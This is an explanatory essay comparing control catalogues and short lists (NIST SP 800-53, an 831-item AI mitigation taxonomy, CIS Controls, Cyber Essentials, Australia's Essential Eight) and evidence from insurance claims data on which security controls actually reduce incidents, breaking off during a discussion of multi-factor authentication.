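# Prioritizing AI safety controls when resources cannot cover them all

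## Safety controls and why there are more than anyone can implement

A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Organisations that run computer systems, chemical plants or hospitals all use controls, and most could add many more. Choosing which to put in place first and which to leave out is an old problem in computer security, where one official list has more than a thousand entries. AI developers now face it too, because governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed hundreds of measures for AI within a few years.

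The code that a bank texts to a customer's phone at login is a security control, because a thief who has the password still needs the phone. An AI counterpart is an output filter, a second program that checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it and blocks it if it contains, for instance, instructions for making a nerve agent. Controls can also be procedures rather than software, such as background checks on staff or a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Writers in different fields also call these measures safeguards, countermeasures or mitigations.

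Risk usually means the possibility that something bad happens, and it depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be. A control reduces the likelihood, the severity or both. The risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place is called residual risk. At the bank, it includes the chance that a thief phones a customer, pretends to be from the fraud department and asks for the code. With the chatbot, it includes the chance that a user splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces. Residual risk almost never reaches zero, so a control should be judged by how much risk it removes.

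A catalogue is a document that lists controls as completely as its authors can manage.

### The NIST catalogue

The standard example of a control catalogue is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must take their minimum controls from it, except for national security systems, which follow separate rules. Anyone else may use it.

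NIST SP 800‑53 Revision 5 has 1,014 active entries in 20 families, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. That count draws on NIST's own data file. The often-quoted figure of about 1,200 is somewhat high. ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800‑53 R5 Control Families*, a vendor's page, gives 1,189, but includes entries that NIST has withdrawn. The families vary widely in size. System and communications protection has 139 entries and access control has 131, while planning has 11.

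An entry is either a base control or an enhancement that adds to one. "Account management" is a base control in the access control family. Its enhancements include disabling accounts, logging out inactive users, and monitoring accounts for unusual use.

NIST does not expect an organisation to implement all 1,014 controls. A companion volume, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sets out three starting selections, or baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. To choose one, an organisation rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, if someone altered it, and if the system went down. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest decides the baseline. A system that holds nothing secret but must never go down therefore gets the high baseline, although the organisation may then downgrade some of the controls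 that only protect secrecy.

NIST's long tables mark which baselines each entry belongs to. Heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022), a blogger's tally of NIST's data, counts 149 entries in the low baseline, 287 in moderate and 370 in high. NIST has revised the catalogue since, so the totals may be off by a few. The high baseline covers little more than a third of the active catalogue, and more than 600 entries are in no security baseline. In account management, for example, the base control is in all three baselines, disabling accounts is added at moderate, monitoring for unusual use is added at high, and "dynamic privilege management" is in none.

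The organisation then tailors its baseline. It drops controls that do not apply, replaces impractical ones, adds controls against threats specific to its situation, and records its reasons.

The baselines substantially reduce the number of controls but don't rank them. They sort systems by how much damage a failure would do, without estimating how much risk each control removes. A town council with two IT staff can't tell from the low baseline which of its 149 controls to implement first. NIST acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote: the baselines assume an organisation with the structure and resources to implement them, which federal agencies generally have but municipalities, first responders and small businesses may not.

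### 831 measures for AI

AI has no single catalogue of comparable standing. The nearest is *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which compiles 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Its working definition of a mitigation, "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", is close to the definition of a control given above.

The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, used a rapid evidence scan, which is quicker and less exhaustive than a systematic review. They started from documents they already knew, followed the references and looked for further work by prominent authors and organisations. The final 13 documents included NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a Californian bill. The researchers first tried using language models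 to extract the measures, but did it by hand because the models sometimes invented, merged or missed entries. They grouped the measures from four documents into draft categories, tested the categories on a new document, revised them, and went through this cycle three times.

The product is the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, with four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Examples of what it holds | Entries | Share |
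|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Board structure, risk management, whistleblower protection | 248 | 30% |
| Technical and security | Protection of the model against theft, alignment, content filters | 101 | 12% |
| Operational process | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release | 295 | 36% |
| Transparency and accountability | Documentation, incident reporting, access for outside researchers | 171 | 21% |
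| Unclassified | "Avoiding hype", safety culture | 16 | 2% |

Technical measures make up only about an eighth of the total. Two subcategories, testing and auditing (127 entries) and risk management (125), together account for 30%, and many of their entries are ways to identify risks. A test lowers a risk only if somebody acts on the result. Much smaller subcategories include model alignment (nine entries), which covers technical methods for getting a system to follow human values and intentions, and staged deployment (eight), in which a developer widens access step by step and checks safety before each step.

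How often a control is counted need not reflect its importance. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier write-up of the same project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, stresses this point and gives the example of alignment, which it describes as rarely mentioned despite its fundamental importance for catastrophic risks. The totals for the 13 documents also add up to exactly 831, which suggests that a measure proposed in two documents was counted twice, so the number of different ideas is probably smaller. Two government documents, NIST's profile with 203 entries and a British paper on frontier AI with 170, supply 45% of the total, so the distribution depends a good deal on how finely those two documents divide up their advice.

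Saeri and colleagues classify the measures but do not rank them, and they say explicitly that they did not assess the measures' effectiveness, cost or interactions. Even a rough sort would be hard, because four of the 13 documents do not tie their measures to particular risks. A company worried about misinformation needs different controls from one worried that its model could help build weapons, and readers of those four documents would have to match controls to risks themselves.

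### Why catalogues grow

Control catalogues are long partly because they serve many kinds of reader. NIST wrote SP 800-53 for office computers, phones, industrial control systems, weapons and spacecraft, and a control that is useless to most readers may be essential to a few. In Revision 5, NIST also moved the baselines into a separate volume so that software developers, systems engineers and business owners could each select controls in their own way. This is sensible, but it probably weakens the pressure to keep the catalogue short, because selection is now left to its users.

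The catalogue also grows in response to events. In the summer of 2025, NIST (2025) drafted changes on software updates and patches in response to a presidential executive order and opened them for two weeks of expedited comment ending August 5. By August 27, the catalogue had three new entries. Anyone may propose more controls at any time. NIST also withdraws entries, but the access control tables mark withdrawn items as incorporated into other entries, so the count falls while most of the work presumably remains.

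The deeper reason is that events can justify adding a security measure to a list but never removing one, as Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Suppose an expert claims that a system is insecure without measure X. A breach would seem to confirm the claim, but no observation could count against it, because a system that has not been breached may still be breached later.

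The milder claim that X improves security is not much easier to test. A study could compare people who use X with people who don't, but finding no difference would be weak evidence against X. X may matter only in an attack that didn't happen during the study, just as lifeboats matter only if the ship sinks. Attackers may also have had an easier way in at the time. And if an attack hits one user in a million per year, a study would need millions of users and several years to detect any effect.

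This suggests that a cautious compiler of a catalogue will include a doubtful control to avoid blame, though that is an inference and not something Herley measured. If the compiler leaves the control out and a breach follows that it would have stopped, everyone can see the omission. Nobody finds out if an included control does nothing, even though thousands of organisations each waste a little effort on it.

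Herley acknowledges that his argument applies only to claims that a measure is necessary, or that it improves security in some way nobody can observe. If researchers can state the conditions under which a measure should change outcomes, and then check whether it does, they can test the claim and could in principle rank measures by the size of their effects. How often this is possible is an empirical question, and the prospects are poor for very rare harms.

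Long catalogues are still useful, even if no organisation can implement every control. NIST compares its own to a toolbox, which is worth having even if no job needs every tool. A catalogue gives people in different organisations a common vocabulary, which AI still lacks. Saeri and colleagues found that different people used "red teaming", roughly attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, to mean quite different activities. A catalogue also helps when an organisation can't implement the obvious control. For example, a small organisation may have too few staff to split sensitive duties between people, and NIST suggests more frequent audits or stronger personnel screening as possible substitutes. Specialists can also build on an existing list instead of starting again, as NIST is doing with a project to adapt SP 800-53 controls to AI systems.

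### What a control costs

Controls require human effort as well as money, and money is often not the largest burden. Some controls take a lot of resources to set up and few afterwards, while others use resources every day. Herley points out that waste is far more serious in the second group, particularly when the control consumes human effort. NIST notes that when one part of an organisation runs a control on behalf of many systems, the cost is spread across all of them.

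Skilled staff are harder to get than software. An audit log is easy to turn on, but someone competent has to read it. The pool of qualified people is even smaller for AI. Few people can test a new model for dangerous abilities, and those same people may also be needed to design the safeguards.

Every test that must finish before a release also delays it, and in a competitive industry managers care about each week lost. NIST accepts that an organisation may consider schedule, along with cost and performance, when choosing its controls.

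Controls can also make a system less useful. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will turn away some toxicologists. In the worst case a control does harm, and NIST allows organisations to reject controls that would interfere with their mission or endanger people. An automatic screen lock works well in an office, but it could delay an operator who must use a console within seconds, so guarding the room may be better there.

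Budgets don't account for the attention that controls take. Security advice to ordinary users is often written as if following it took no attention. In Herley's example, someone with 100 accounts who used a different random password of moderate strength for each would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Most users appear to ignore long, unordered lists of instructions altogether, and something similar can happen with a security team or a board. A weak control takes time from the strong ones, so adding it can raise the total risk even if it does a little good on its own.

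### What one more control adds

The central difficulty is that a control's effect depends on which other controls are in place. Its standalone effect is how much it would reduce risk if it were the only control. Its marginal risk reduction is how much it further reduces risk when added to the controls already there. The two can differ greatly, and only the marginal risk reduction matters when deciding what to do next.

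Suppose an AI developer already has a good output filter and is considering buying another that catches nearly every dangerous answer when tested alone. If both filters were trained on much the same examples, the second will tend to miss the same answers as the first and so add almost no protection. A mediocre control of a different kind, such as checking who users are before giving them access to the riskiest functions, might remove more of the remaining risk.

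Controls can also be worth more together than separately. An alarm and a response team each do nothing without the other, but together they may be among the best controls an organisation has. NIST similarly says that protection usually comes from a set of controls that reinforce one another rather than from a single control. In its example, secure remote login requires five controls from the catalogue. NIST adds that assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one at a time, although the overall protection may remain intact when one fails.

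No catalogue can therefore print a correct marginal value beside each control, because the value depends on what the reader has already done. Organisations still have to choose. One that adopts a baseline of 287 controls but has the people to implement only 60 of them well this year will either implement some set of 60 or do all 287 badly. If nobody decides the order, it will depend on which controls are easy, which ones the auditor asks about, which ones vendors sell, and what went wrong last month. Herley observes that when people cannot rank a list, anything short of doing all of it has to be unsystematic. NIST requires organisations to justify in writing each control they remove from a baseline, but a control can stay on the list with a planned date and still get little attention for years. The CIS Controls, cybersecurity's best-known short list, are an attempt to put the order in writing.

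## How cybersecurity reduced a large catalogue to a short list

In the mid-2000s Tony Sager led a large group at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that looked for weaknesses in computer systems and kept finding the same ones. Plenty of good security guidance already existed, some of it from the NSA, but Sager recalls in *What's in a Name?* that it left most people more overwhelmed than empowered. People most often asked him, "what do I do first?"

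Sager called a meeting to answer the question, and insisted that nobody could solve all of cybersecurity in one meeting or with one list. The meeting produced a two-page letter to friends in the US government, with advice for anyone who didn't know how to start. According to the controls' introduction, which QualiWare reposted, the NSA began this work in 2008 partly because most security programmes had become compliance-reporting exercises that took resources away from dealing with attacks.

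The letter soon grew into a volunteer project under the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the project's list was called the Consensus Audit Guidelines. SANS, a security training institute, lists contributors from the US military, the nuclear laboratories, the FBI, British and Australian government agencies, and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. According to a SANS history quoted by Security Current, they agreed on only 20 controls, which surprised them. In early 2009 they sent a draft to several hundred organisations, and more than 50 commented.

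SANS later took over the list, and most people called it the SANS Top 20. Since 2015 it has belonged to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit. The 2019 edition had 20 controls, divided into 171 sub-controls. The current structure has 18 controls and 153 "safeguards" (CIS, 2021). Each safeguard is one specific action, such as setting up a process for configuring computers securely.

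### Known attacks decide the order

The project took its selection rule from a US government cybersecurity initiative. CSIS's *Twenty Important Controls for Effective Cyber Defense and FISMA Compliance* states the rule as "offense must inform defense," meaning that knowledge of attacks that have compromised systems should decide which defences come first. CIS still states the rule strictly, admitting only controls that can be shown to stop known real-world attacks.

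Requiring somebody to name the attack that a control would stop reverses the burden of proof that lets catalogues grow. It also partly answers Herley, since a claim that a particular control stops a particular attack can at least be tested. The drawback is that the list is based on past attacks.

The NSA turned the rule into a ranking, which SANS printed on a poster in the winter of 2012. Controls gained priority if they stopped known attacks, stopped many kinds of attack, stopped attacks early, or limited the damage from a successful one. The NSA also gave "special consideration" to controls that might help against attacks nobody had discovered yet. It rated all 20 controls from very high to low. The top-rated controls were inventories of an organisation's devices and software, secure configuration, and the continuous search for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit). Secure network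 engineering and penetration tests came last.

An inventory blocks very little by itself, but it probably ranks at the top because other controls depend on it. For example, nobody can update a laptop they don't know they own. Another column of the poster records how controls depend on one another, and the NSA labelled both inventories "foundational". The ranking therefore combined how much a control does against attackers with how much other controls need it.

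NIST's catalogue had its own ordering in those years, based almost entirely on dependencies between controls. Revision 4 of SP 800-53, published in 2013, gave each control in a baseline a priority code. Organisations were to implement P1 controls first, then P2, then P3, while P0 marked controls that were in no baseline. NIST's *Unofficial Markup SP 800-53, Revision 4, Appendix D*, which shows the final public draft, explains that this sequence helps to put in place first the controls on which others depend. It also warns that the codes were only for sequencing, not for selecting controls, and that following them implied no defined level of risk mitigation until every control in the organisation's plan was in place.

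That second warning removes most of the codes' value for the town council with two IT staff, because the council will never finish its plan. The codes were also too coarse to help much. In the draft, 12 of the 17 access controls that appear in a baseline are P1, as are 15 of the 17 physical and environmental controls, including emergency lighting and protection against water damage. Continuous monitoring is P3, presumably because there must first be something to monitor, not because NIST thought it unimportant. Penetration testing is P1 for high-impact systems, although the NSA had put it in its bottom tier. The two agencies were answering different questions, and their orderings would contradict each other if both were rankings by importance.

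Revision 5 dropped the priority codes in 2020. A plausible reason, judging by NIST's own warnings, is that people would read "priority 1" as "most important" regardless of the small print. An organisation that uses the catalogue today has to work out its own order for the controls or borrow one.

### Three groups, sorted by cost

CIS offers such an order through its implementation groups. According to CIS, the volunteers who maintain the controls sorted the safeguards into three groups by how difficult and costly they are to implement. CIS says every enterprise should have the safeguards in the first group, which are the cheapest and easiest. The second and third groups add safeguards for organisations that face more sophisticated attackers or hold more critical data.

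The first group has 56 of the 153 safeguards. Curtis Dukes, a CIS vice president, said in Government Technology's *CIS releases new data road maps to guide cyber upgrades* that an organisation should do those 56 first and then use a risk assessment to decide whether it needs more. CIS originally called the group "basic cyber hygiene". Sager writes that some readers took "basic" to mean "easy", so CIS changed the word to "essential".

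The implementation groups differ from the NSA's ranking more than their shared history suggests. The NSA sorted controls mainly by how they affect attackers, while the implementation groups sort safeguards by what defenders need to implement them. An expensive safeguard can therefore land in the third group even if it stops far more than a cheap one in the first. This is a reasonable way to sort them, since a small firm that attempts a difficult control will often do it badly. But a safeguard's place in the first group is not evidence that it removes much risk.

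CIS needed a separate check for that, so it built the Community Defense Model. According to CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model*, the model was meant to establish how strong a defence the first group provides and how an organisation should choose further safeguards from the other two groups.

### The Community Defense Model

Version 2.0, from September 2021, works in four steps. CIS first read reports on recent incidents and chose five types of attack to defend against: malware, ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's data for payment), hacking of web applications, misuse of access by insiders, and targeted intrusions. Version 1.0 had relied mainly on the annual breach report from the telecoms company Verizon. Version 2.0 used 35 sources, according to Dukes in Tripwire's *Behind the Community Defense Model with the Center for Internet Security (CIS)*.

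CIS then broke each attack type into techniques using ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. For example, phishing is a technique, and sending a phishing email with a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. An attack type's techniques and sub-techniques together make up its attack pattern.

The third step was to match safeguards to techniques. In version 1.0, CIS matched its safeguards to the general mitigations that MITRE lists for each technique. This was crude because a safeguard could get credit for every technique under a broad mitigation. For version 2.0, CIS matched each safeguard only to the techniques and sub-techniques it can mitigate or detect. A safeguard that only detects an attacker helps only if somebody responds in time.

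Finally, CIS counted the techniques that have at least one matching safeguard. The resulting percentage is coverage.

| Techniques counted | First group (56 safeguards) | All 153 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All of ATT&CK | 74% | 86% |
| The five attack types together | 77% | 91% |
| Ransomware | 78% | 92% |

For the other attack types, the first group covers 77% of the techniques used in malware, 83% in targeted intrusions, and 86% in both web application hacking and insider misuse. The most useful safeguard by this measure is the process for secure configuration, which CIS calls a linchpin for all five attack types.

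The first 56 safeguards cover 74% of ATT&CK, and the remaining 97 add only 12 percentage points. CIS takes this as strong support for starting with the first group, and it is, as far as coverage goes. The small gain does not mean that the other 97 are nearly worthless, because a technique counts as covered once a single safeguard matches it. A second safeguard against the same technique adds nothing to the total, even if it would catch most attacks that get past the first.

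### Why coverage is not risk reduction

Covering 78% of ransomware techniques could reduce ransomware by much more or much less than 78%, because the count gives every technique the same weight, however often attackers use it and however much damage follows. Suppose a ransomware gang has three ways into firms. Of every 100 attacks, 70 start with a malicious email, 25 with a stolen password and 5 with a flaw in some obscure product. A firm that covers stolen passwords and the obscure flaw stops 30 attacks, while a firm that covers email and stolen passwords stops 95, although both cover two of the three techniques.

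Those figures also assume that the safeguards work perfectly. If the second firm's email filter catches only half of the malicious messages, the firm stops 60 attacks instead of 95, while its coverage stays at two thirds. CIS stated this condition when it described the results of version 1.0, where one score depended on "properly implementing" the safeguards. CIS also publishes recommended settings for Windows, and its *Cyber-Attack Defense* explains that a match there means a recommendation "potentially mitigates, or disrupts" a step in an attack, which is a much weaker claim than saying it prevents that step.

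The gang can also change its methods. Once email stops working, it can put more effort into the obscure flaw, which used to account for only 5 attacks in 100. Blocking a technique helps most when the attacker has no easy substitute for it, and the count doesn't include that information.

Coverage can also understate how much a defender has reduced risk. An attack is a series of steps, and a defender who reliably blocks one essential step stops the attack, whatever happens at the others. A firm with tested offline backups may avoid much of the damage from ransomware even if its coverage is modest. The true reduction in risk could therefore be well above or well below 78%, and the model gives no way to tell which.

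The scores also depend on how CIS counts. In version 1.0, the first group covered 100% of insider misuse techniques; in version 2.0 it covers 86%. For targeted intrusions, the full set of controls covered 80% in version 1.0, while the first group alone covers 83% in version 2.0. Between the two versions, CIS revised the controls, moved to a newer edition of ATT&CK and tightened the matching, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the change reflects better or worse defences.

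Coverage is more reliable for finding gaps than for measuring safety. A technique that no safeguard matches is a definite gap, and by CIS's figures about 14% of ATT&CK techniques have no match. A firm worried about one kind of attack can also use the mapping to find the relevant safeguards.

### The critique of the CIS Controls

The controls are popular but have attracted little scholarly attention. *A Critical View on CIS Controls*, a 2019 paper by Stjepan Groš, a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb, is the main critique. Groš found only one earlier critique, a 2011 blog post by Ben Tomhave, who complained that the controls read like a wish list, suited only large companies and served to sell products.

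Groš's most damaging criticism is that the public record doesn't show how the participants weighed one control against another, although it shows that many organisations took part, that they discussed at length which controls to include and that outsiders sent comments. Promoters of the list cited the participants' eminence instead of explaining how they weighed the controls, which Groš calls an appeal to authority. Accounts of the list's origin also differ. Sager says it began with a meeting at the NSA, whereas Groš says SANS and CIS approached the NSA with a proposal.

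He also tried to check the evidence for the list but could not. One claim was that the controls had shown "remarkable alignment" with 3,085 attacks on the US State Department in 2009, but nobody had published the attacks, the method or a definition of alignment. He could not check the much-quoted fall of more than 88% in the department's risk scores for the same reason.

Groš also questions the idea of a universal list. Risk depends on what an organisation owns and who wants to attack it, so he doubts that anyone can assess it on everybody's behalf. CIS itself warned in its document that the controls were not a one-size-fits-all solution, and in 2018 it published a method for risk assessment. In his view, the short list had become another catalogue with a risk management process attached, which was what it was meant to avoid. He adds that a security professional who feels lost in too much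 information may not be a very good one.

Some of these criticisms have answers. The implementation groups address much of the complaint about company size. The Community Defense Model, which came out after the critique, defines "known attack" by the techniques attackers use, as Groš had guessed. On universality, Dukes's advice to do the first group and then assess risk seems to me a sensible compromise, provided that most organisations face much the same attackers at the start. Lewis (2013), writing for CSIS, offers some evidence that they do, citing surveys in which 80 to 90% of successful breaches of corporate networks required only the most basic techniques. The jibe about professionals doesn't apply to the intended readers, because Sager had in mind companies that can't set priorities for themselves, and Groš concedes that a few such companies might benefit.

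Lewis also reports that the NSA and Australia's signals intelligence agency separately studied how hackers got into networks in 2009 and 2010, and that each drew up a list of measures that would stop almost all attacks. SANS names the Australian agency among the contributors to the American list, so the two efforts were not wholly independent. Agreement between them is therefore less reassuring about a selection process that neither team fully documented.

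The model leaves other objections unanswered. CIS uses it to test the list after the fact, which does not explain the original choices. The experts who help write the controls also help CIS apply the model, so it is not the outside scrutiny Groš wanted. He argued that nobody in the business has much reason to find fault with the controls, because SANS sells courses on them, vendors sell products to implement them, and customers who have paid for both prefer to think the money was well spent. He asked for case studies recording which controls an organisation implemented, how well, and whether it was breached afterwards, and a count of techniques includes none of this information.

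### Britain's five controls

A British study of an even shorter list comes closer to what Groš wanted, because its researchers examined real companies. In 2014 the UK government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate that firms can earn by implementing five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patch management (installing security updates promptly). Officials and industry experts had picked the five by working out which attacks were most common and what would stop them, according to *The reality of cyber risk* by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The government soon required the certificate for some of its contracts.

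*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a government-funded study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, describes itself as the first evaluation of the scheme's effectiveness. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. They studied four small or medium-sized firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. They reviewed network designs and settings and interviewed staff rather than attack live systems, which could have caused disruption. Two researchers independently judged which vulnerabilities applied to each firm and whether the five controls would deal with them.

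Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The researchers judged that the controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69.3%), partly mitigate 40 (29.2%) and not mitigate the other 2. The controls would therefore at least partly mitigate 98.5% of the applicable vulnerabilities.

The breakdown by firm bears on the dispute about universal lists. Exposure varied with the nature of each business. The web developer had to keep many versions of many browsers to test its clients' sites, which exposed it to the vulnerabilities in all of them. The hotel's guests brought their own devices. Both firms had simple networks but more applicable vulnerabilities than the scientific group. The share that the controls would fully mitigate was nevertheless similar at all four firms, between 62% and 72%. Groš is right that risks differ from firm to firm, but the same five controls may still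 be a good start for all of them. With only four firms, this is suggestive at best, and Such and colleagues urge care in generalising.

The 98.5% figure measures expert judgement about hypothetical attacks, since no attacker tried anything. Of the 40 partial cases, 38 depended on a software or hardware vendor releasing a fix, and the firm would remain exposed until then. The researchers also assumed that firms follow the guidelines almost perfectly, although they note evidence that people often don't install updates as they should. The study covered only attacks that exploit vulnerabilities remotely with readily available tools, so it excluded phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks.

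That scope also shaped the ranking of the five controls. Patch management contributed to the most mitigations and access control to the fewest. This is roughly what one would expect from a sample of published software flaws, since patches fix such flaws. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw, so the sample excludes such attacks. A study that started from break-ins might well have ranked access control much higher.

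Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. A UK government evaluation of the scheme cites an earlier version of the study as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities from the internet, and that none were mitigated without them. The 99% appears to combine full and partial mitigation. The evaluation also found that 82% of surveyed users were confident that the controls protect against common threats but, for the reasons Herley gives, such confidence is weak evidence.

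Ten years after the scheme's launch, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had revised its requirements but kept the same five basic controls. The NCSC says this is because even sophisticated attackers repeatedly exploit basic vulnerabilities.

### Australia's Essential Eight

Australia kept raising its requirements. Its signals agency, now called the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), had published 35 strategies against targeted intrusions and singled out four to implement first: updating applications, updating operating systems, limiting administrator privileges, and allowing only approved programs to run. Agencies were to begin with the staff whom intruders were most likely to target, then extend the four to everyone. ASD thus ranked staff as well as controls, which most short lists don't attempt.

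ASD later expanded the four into the Essential Eight by adding multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), regular backups, limits on Microsoft Office macros, and safer settings for programs such as web browsers. It also defined maturity levels so that an organisation could report how thoroughly it had implemented the eight. ASD (2025) describes the Essential Eight as a minimum set that can help against most cyberthreats but not all, and tells organisations to add measures where their circumstances call for it.

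In November 2023 ASD tightened the levels. After assessing how quickly attackers exploit newly discovered vulnerabilities, it put more weight on urgent patching when a vendor rates a flaw as critical (*Essential Eight maturity model changes*, 2023). It also strengthened the requirements for multi-factor authentication. These changes followed the selection rule, which is meant to update what defenders must do when there is new evidence about attackers.

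It also made the scores hard to interpret. In 2023, 25% of federal bodies had reached Maturity Level Two overall. The share then fell to 15% and rose to 22% in 2025, according to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026), and ASD attributes the shortfall against 2023 to the harder requirements. Because the requirements changed, an agency could drop a level while keeping all its defences. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports that organisations had complained about this for years, and that ASD accepted the complaint as one reason for replacing the framework.

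On 15 October 2026, after a public consultation, ASD launched the successor, the ASD Essentials. It has separate chapters for office IT, for the operational technology that runs industrial plants, and for organisations whose systems are entirely in the cloud. This partly addresses Groš's criticism, because a power company and a cloud-only firm now get different lists. But the guidance is also longer, and an organisation must first work out which chapters apply to it.

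The new framework drops maturity levels, and organisations will report their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. That should make it easier to see which defence is weak. ASD is maintaining both frameworks during the transition, and organisations with legal duties under the Essential Eight must keep meeting them until their regulators announce a change.

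## What incident and insurance data show about which security controls work

Groš asked for records of which controls an organisation used, how well it ran them, and whether attackers got in anyway. Insurers hold something close to that, because firms answer a long questionnaire about their security when they apply for cyber insurance and file a claim if they later suffer an attack. An insurer or broker can then compare firms that have a control with firms that don't. In the data for *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report from the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, 9.6% of organisations had a cyber event within a year. Because attacks on firms are this common, a few thousand firms may be enough for a useful comparison, whereas Herley's attack that hits one user in a million would take years to study.

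### Eighteen studies of real attacks

Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, gathered evidence of this kind and used it to rank controls. They accepted only studies that drew on real systems facing real attackers, tested security controls or procedures, and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. A test of how many viruses an antivirus program detects would fail the last condition. These rules also exclude coverage counts and the expert judgements behind the 98.5% figure for Cyber Essentials. Woods and Seymour object that the British researchers drew vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers pick the ones that give the best return for their effort.

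Eighteen studies met the conditions, eleven from industry and seven from universities. In an earlier review, which relied on academic studies, Woods and Rainer Böhme concluded in 2021 that the evidence could not show which measures reduce harm. The newer review reaches an answer largely because insurers, brokers and security companies had begun to publish studies.

The 18 studies yielded 128 variables, each with a number for how strongly it was linked to an outcome. Woods and Seymour could not average these numbers because the outcomes ranged from an infected laptop to an insurance claim and the statistical methods differed. Instead, they grouped similar variables and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. The resulting order therefore doesn't measure how much better one control is than the next.

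Reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker could reach and try to exploit, ranked first. A firm can do this by switching off services it doesn't need, closing network ports, simplifying its systems and hardening them (replacing weak default settings). Patching speed ranked second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim, and that those running software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to file one.

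Attack surface ranks first, but much of it reflects the size of the business. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re similarly found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else. Hardening doesn't make a firm smaller, so the strength of the link between attack surface and attacks overstates what hardening can achieve.

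Below the top two controls, the ranking is much less clear. Monitoring, control of administrator accounts and multi-factor authentication (MFA) were all associated with fewer incidents, but few studies tested each one. Some of the clearest results concern particular products. At-Bay, another insurer, recorded claims from 0.07% of firms using Google's cloud email, 0.14% of those using Microsoft's, and 0.19% of those running Microsoft's email server. Coalition found that firms with exposed Fortinet devices, which staff use to connect remotely, were three times as likely to file a claim. Buyers can use these findings, though the differences may partly reflect which firms choose which product.

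### What Marsh's claims data add

The most often quoted effect sizes come from Marsh McLennan's report. The company matched its clients' questionnaires with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question, it divided the share of firms answering "no" that had an event by the share of firms answering "yes" that had one. It calls this ratio signal strength. A value of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to have an event, and a value of 1 means the control made no visible difference.

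| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it | Fall in events if all the others adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening, with tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Test phishing emails to staff every year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
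| Patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

The last column is calculated from the two columns before it and is not a Marsh McLennan figure. It rests on the generous assumption that the control causes the whole difference between the groups. If a share *p* of firms has a control with signal strength *S*, universal adoption would cut events by 1 − 1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*). For hardening, the expression in brackets is 0.96 + 0.04 × 5.58, or about 1.18, so events would fall by 15%.

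By these figures, a firm that has none of the controls should start with hardening. A government or insurer deciding what to promote would do better with managing administrator rights, which has about half the signal strength of hardening but is still missing at nearly two thirds of firms. A control's marginal effect across all firms depends on how many lack it, as well as on its standalone effect. The reductions linked to each control can't be added together, because firms that have one control tend to have others. Marsh McLennan examined each control in isolation and warns against adding or multiplying its signal strengths.

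The figure for hardening is also fragile, because only 20 firms in a sample of 500 would lack the control. Given the overall event rate of 9.6%, a ratio of 5.58 implies that about 45% of the unhardened firms had an event in a single year. Firms that lack a control 96% of their peers have are probably unusual in other ways too, and some of those 45% would have had an event even with hardening.

### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

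MFA is missing from the table because no single question about it made Marsh McLennan's top ten. Requiring it for remote logins, for administrators and for the most sensitive data had a combined signal strength of 1.44, meaning that firms that did so were about 31% less likely to have an event than firms that did not. MFA was the weakest of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour count in the Marsh data.

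Multifactor authentication (MFA) looks almost perfect when researchers study individual accounts. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity over five months of 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand to identify the accounts attackers had taken over, and the team scaled the counts up to all accounts. It estimated that attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. The ratio of those two rates would be a signal strength of about 127.

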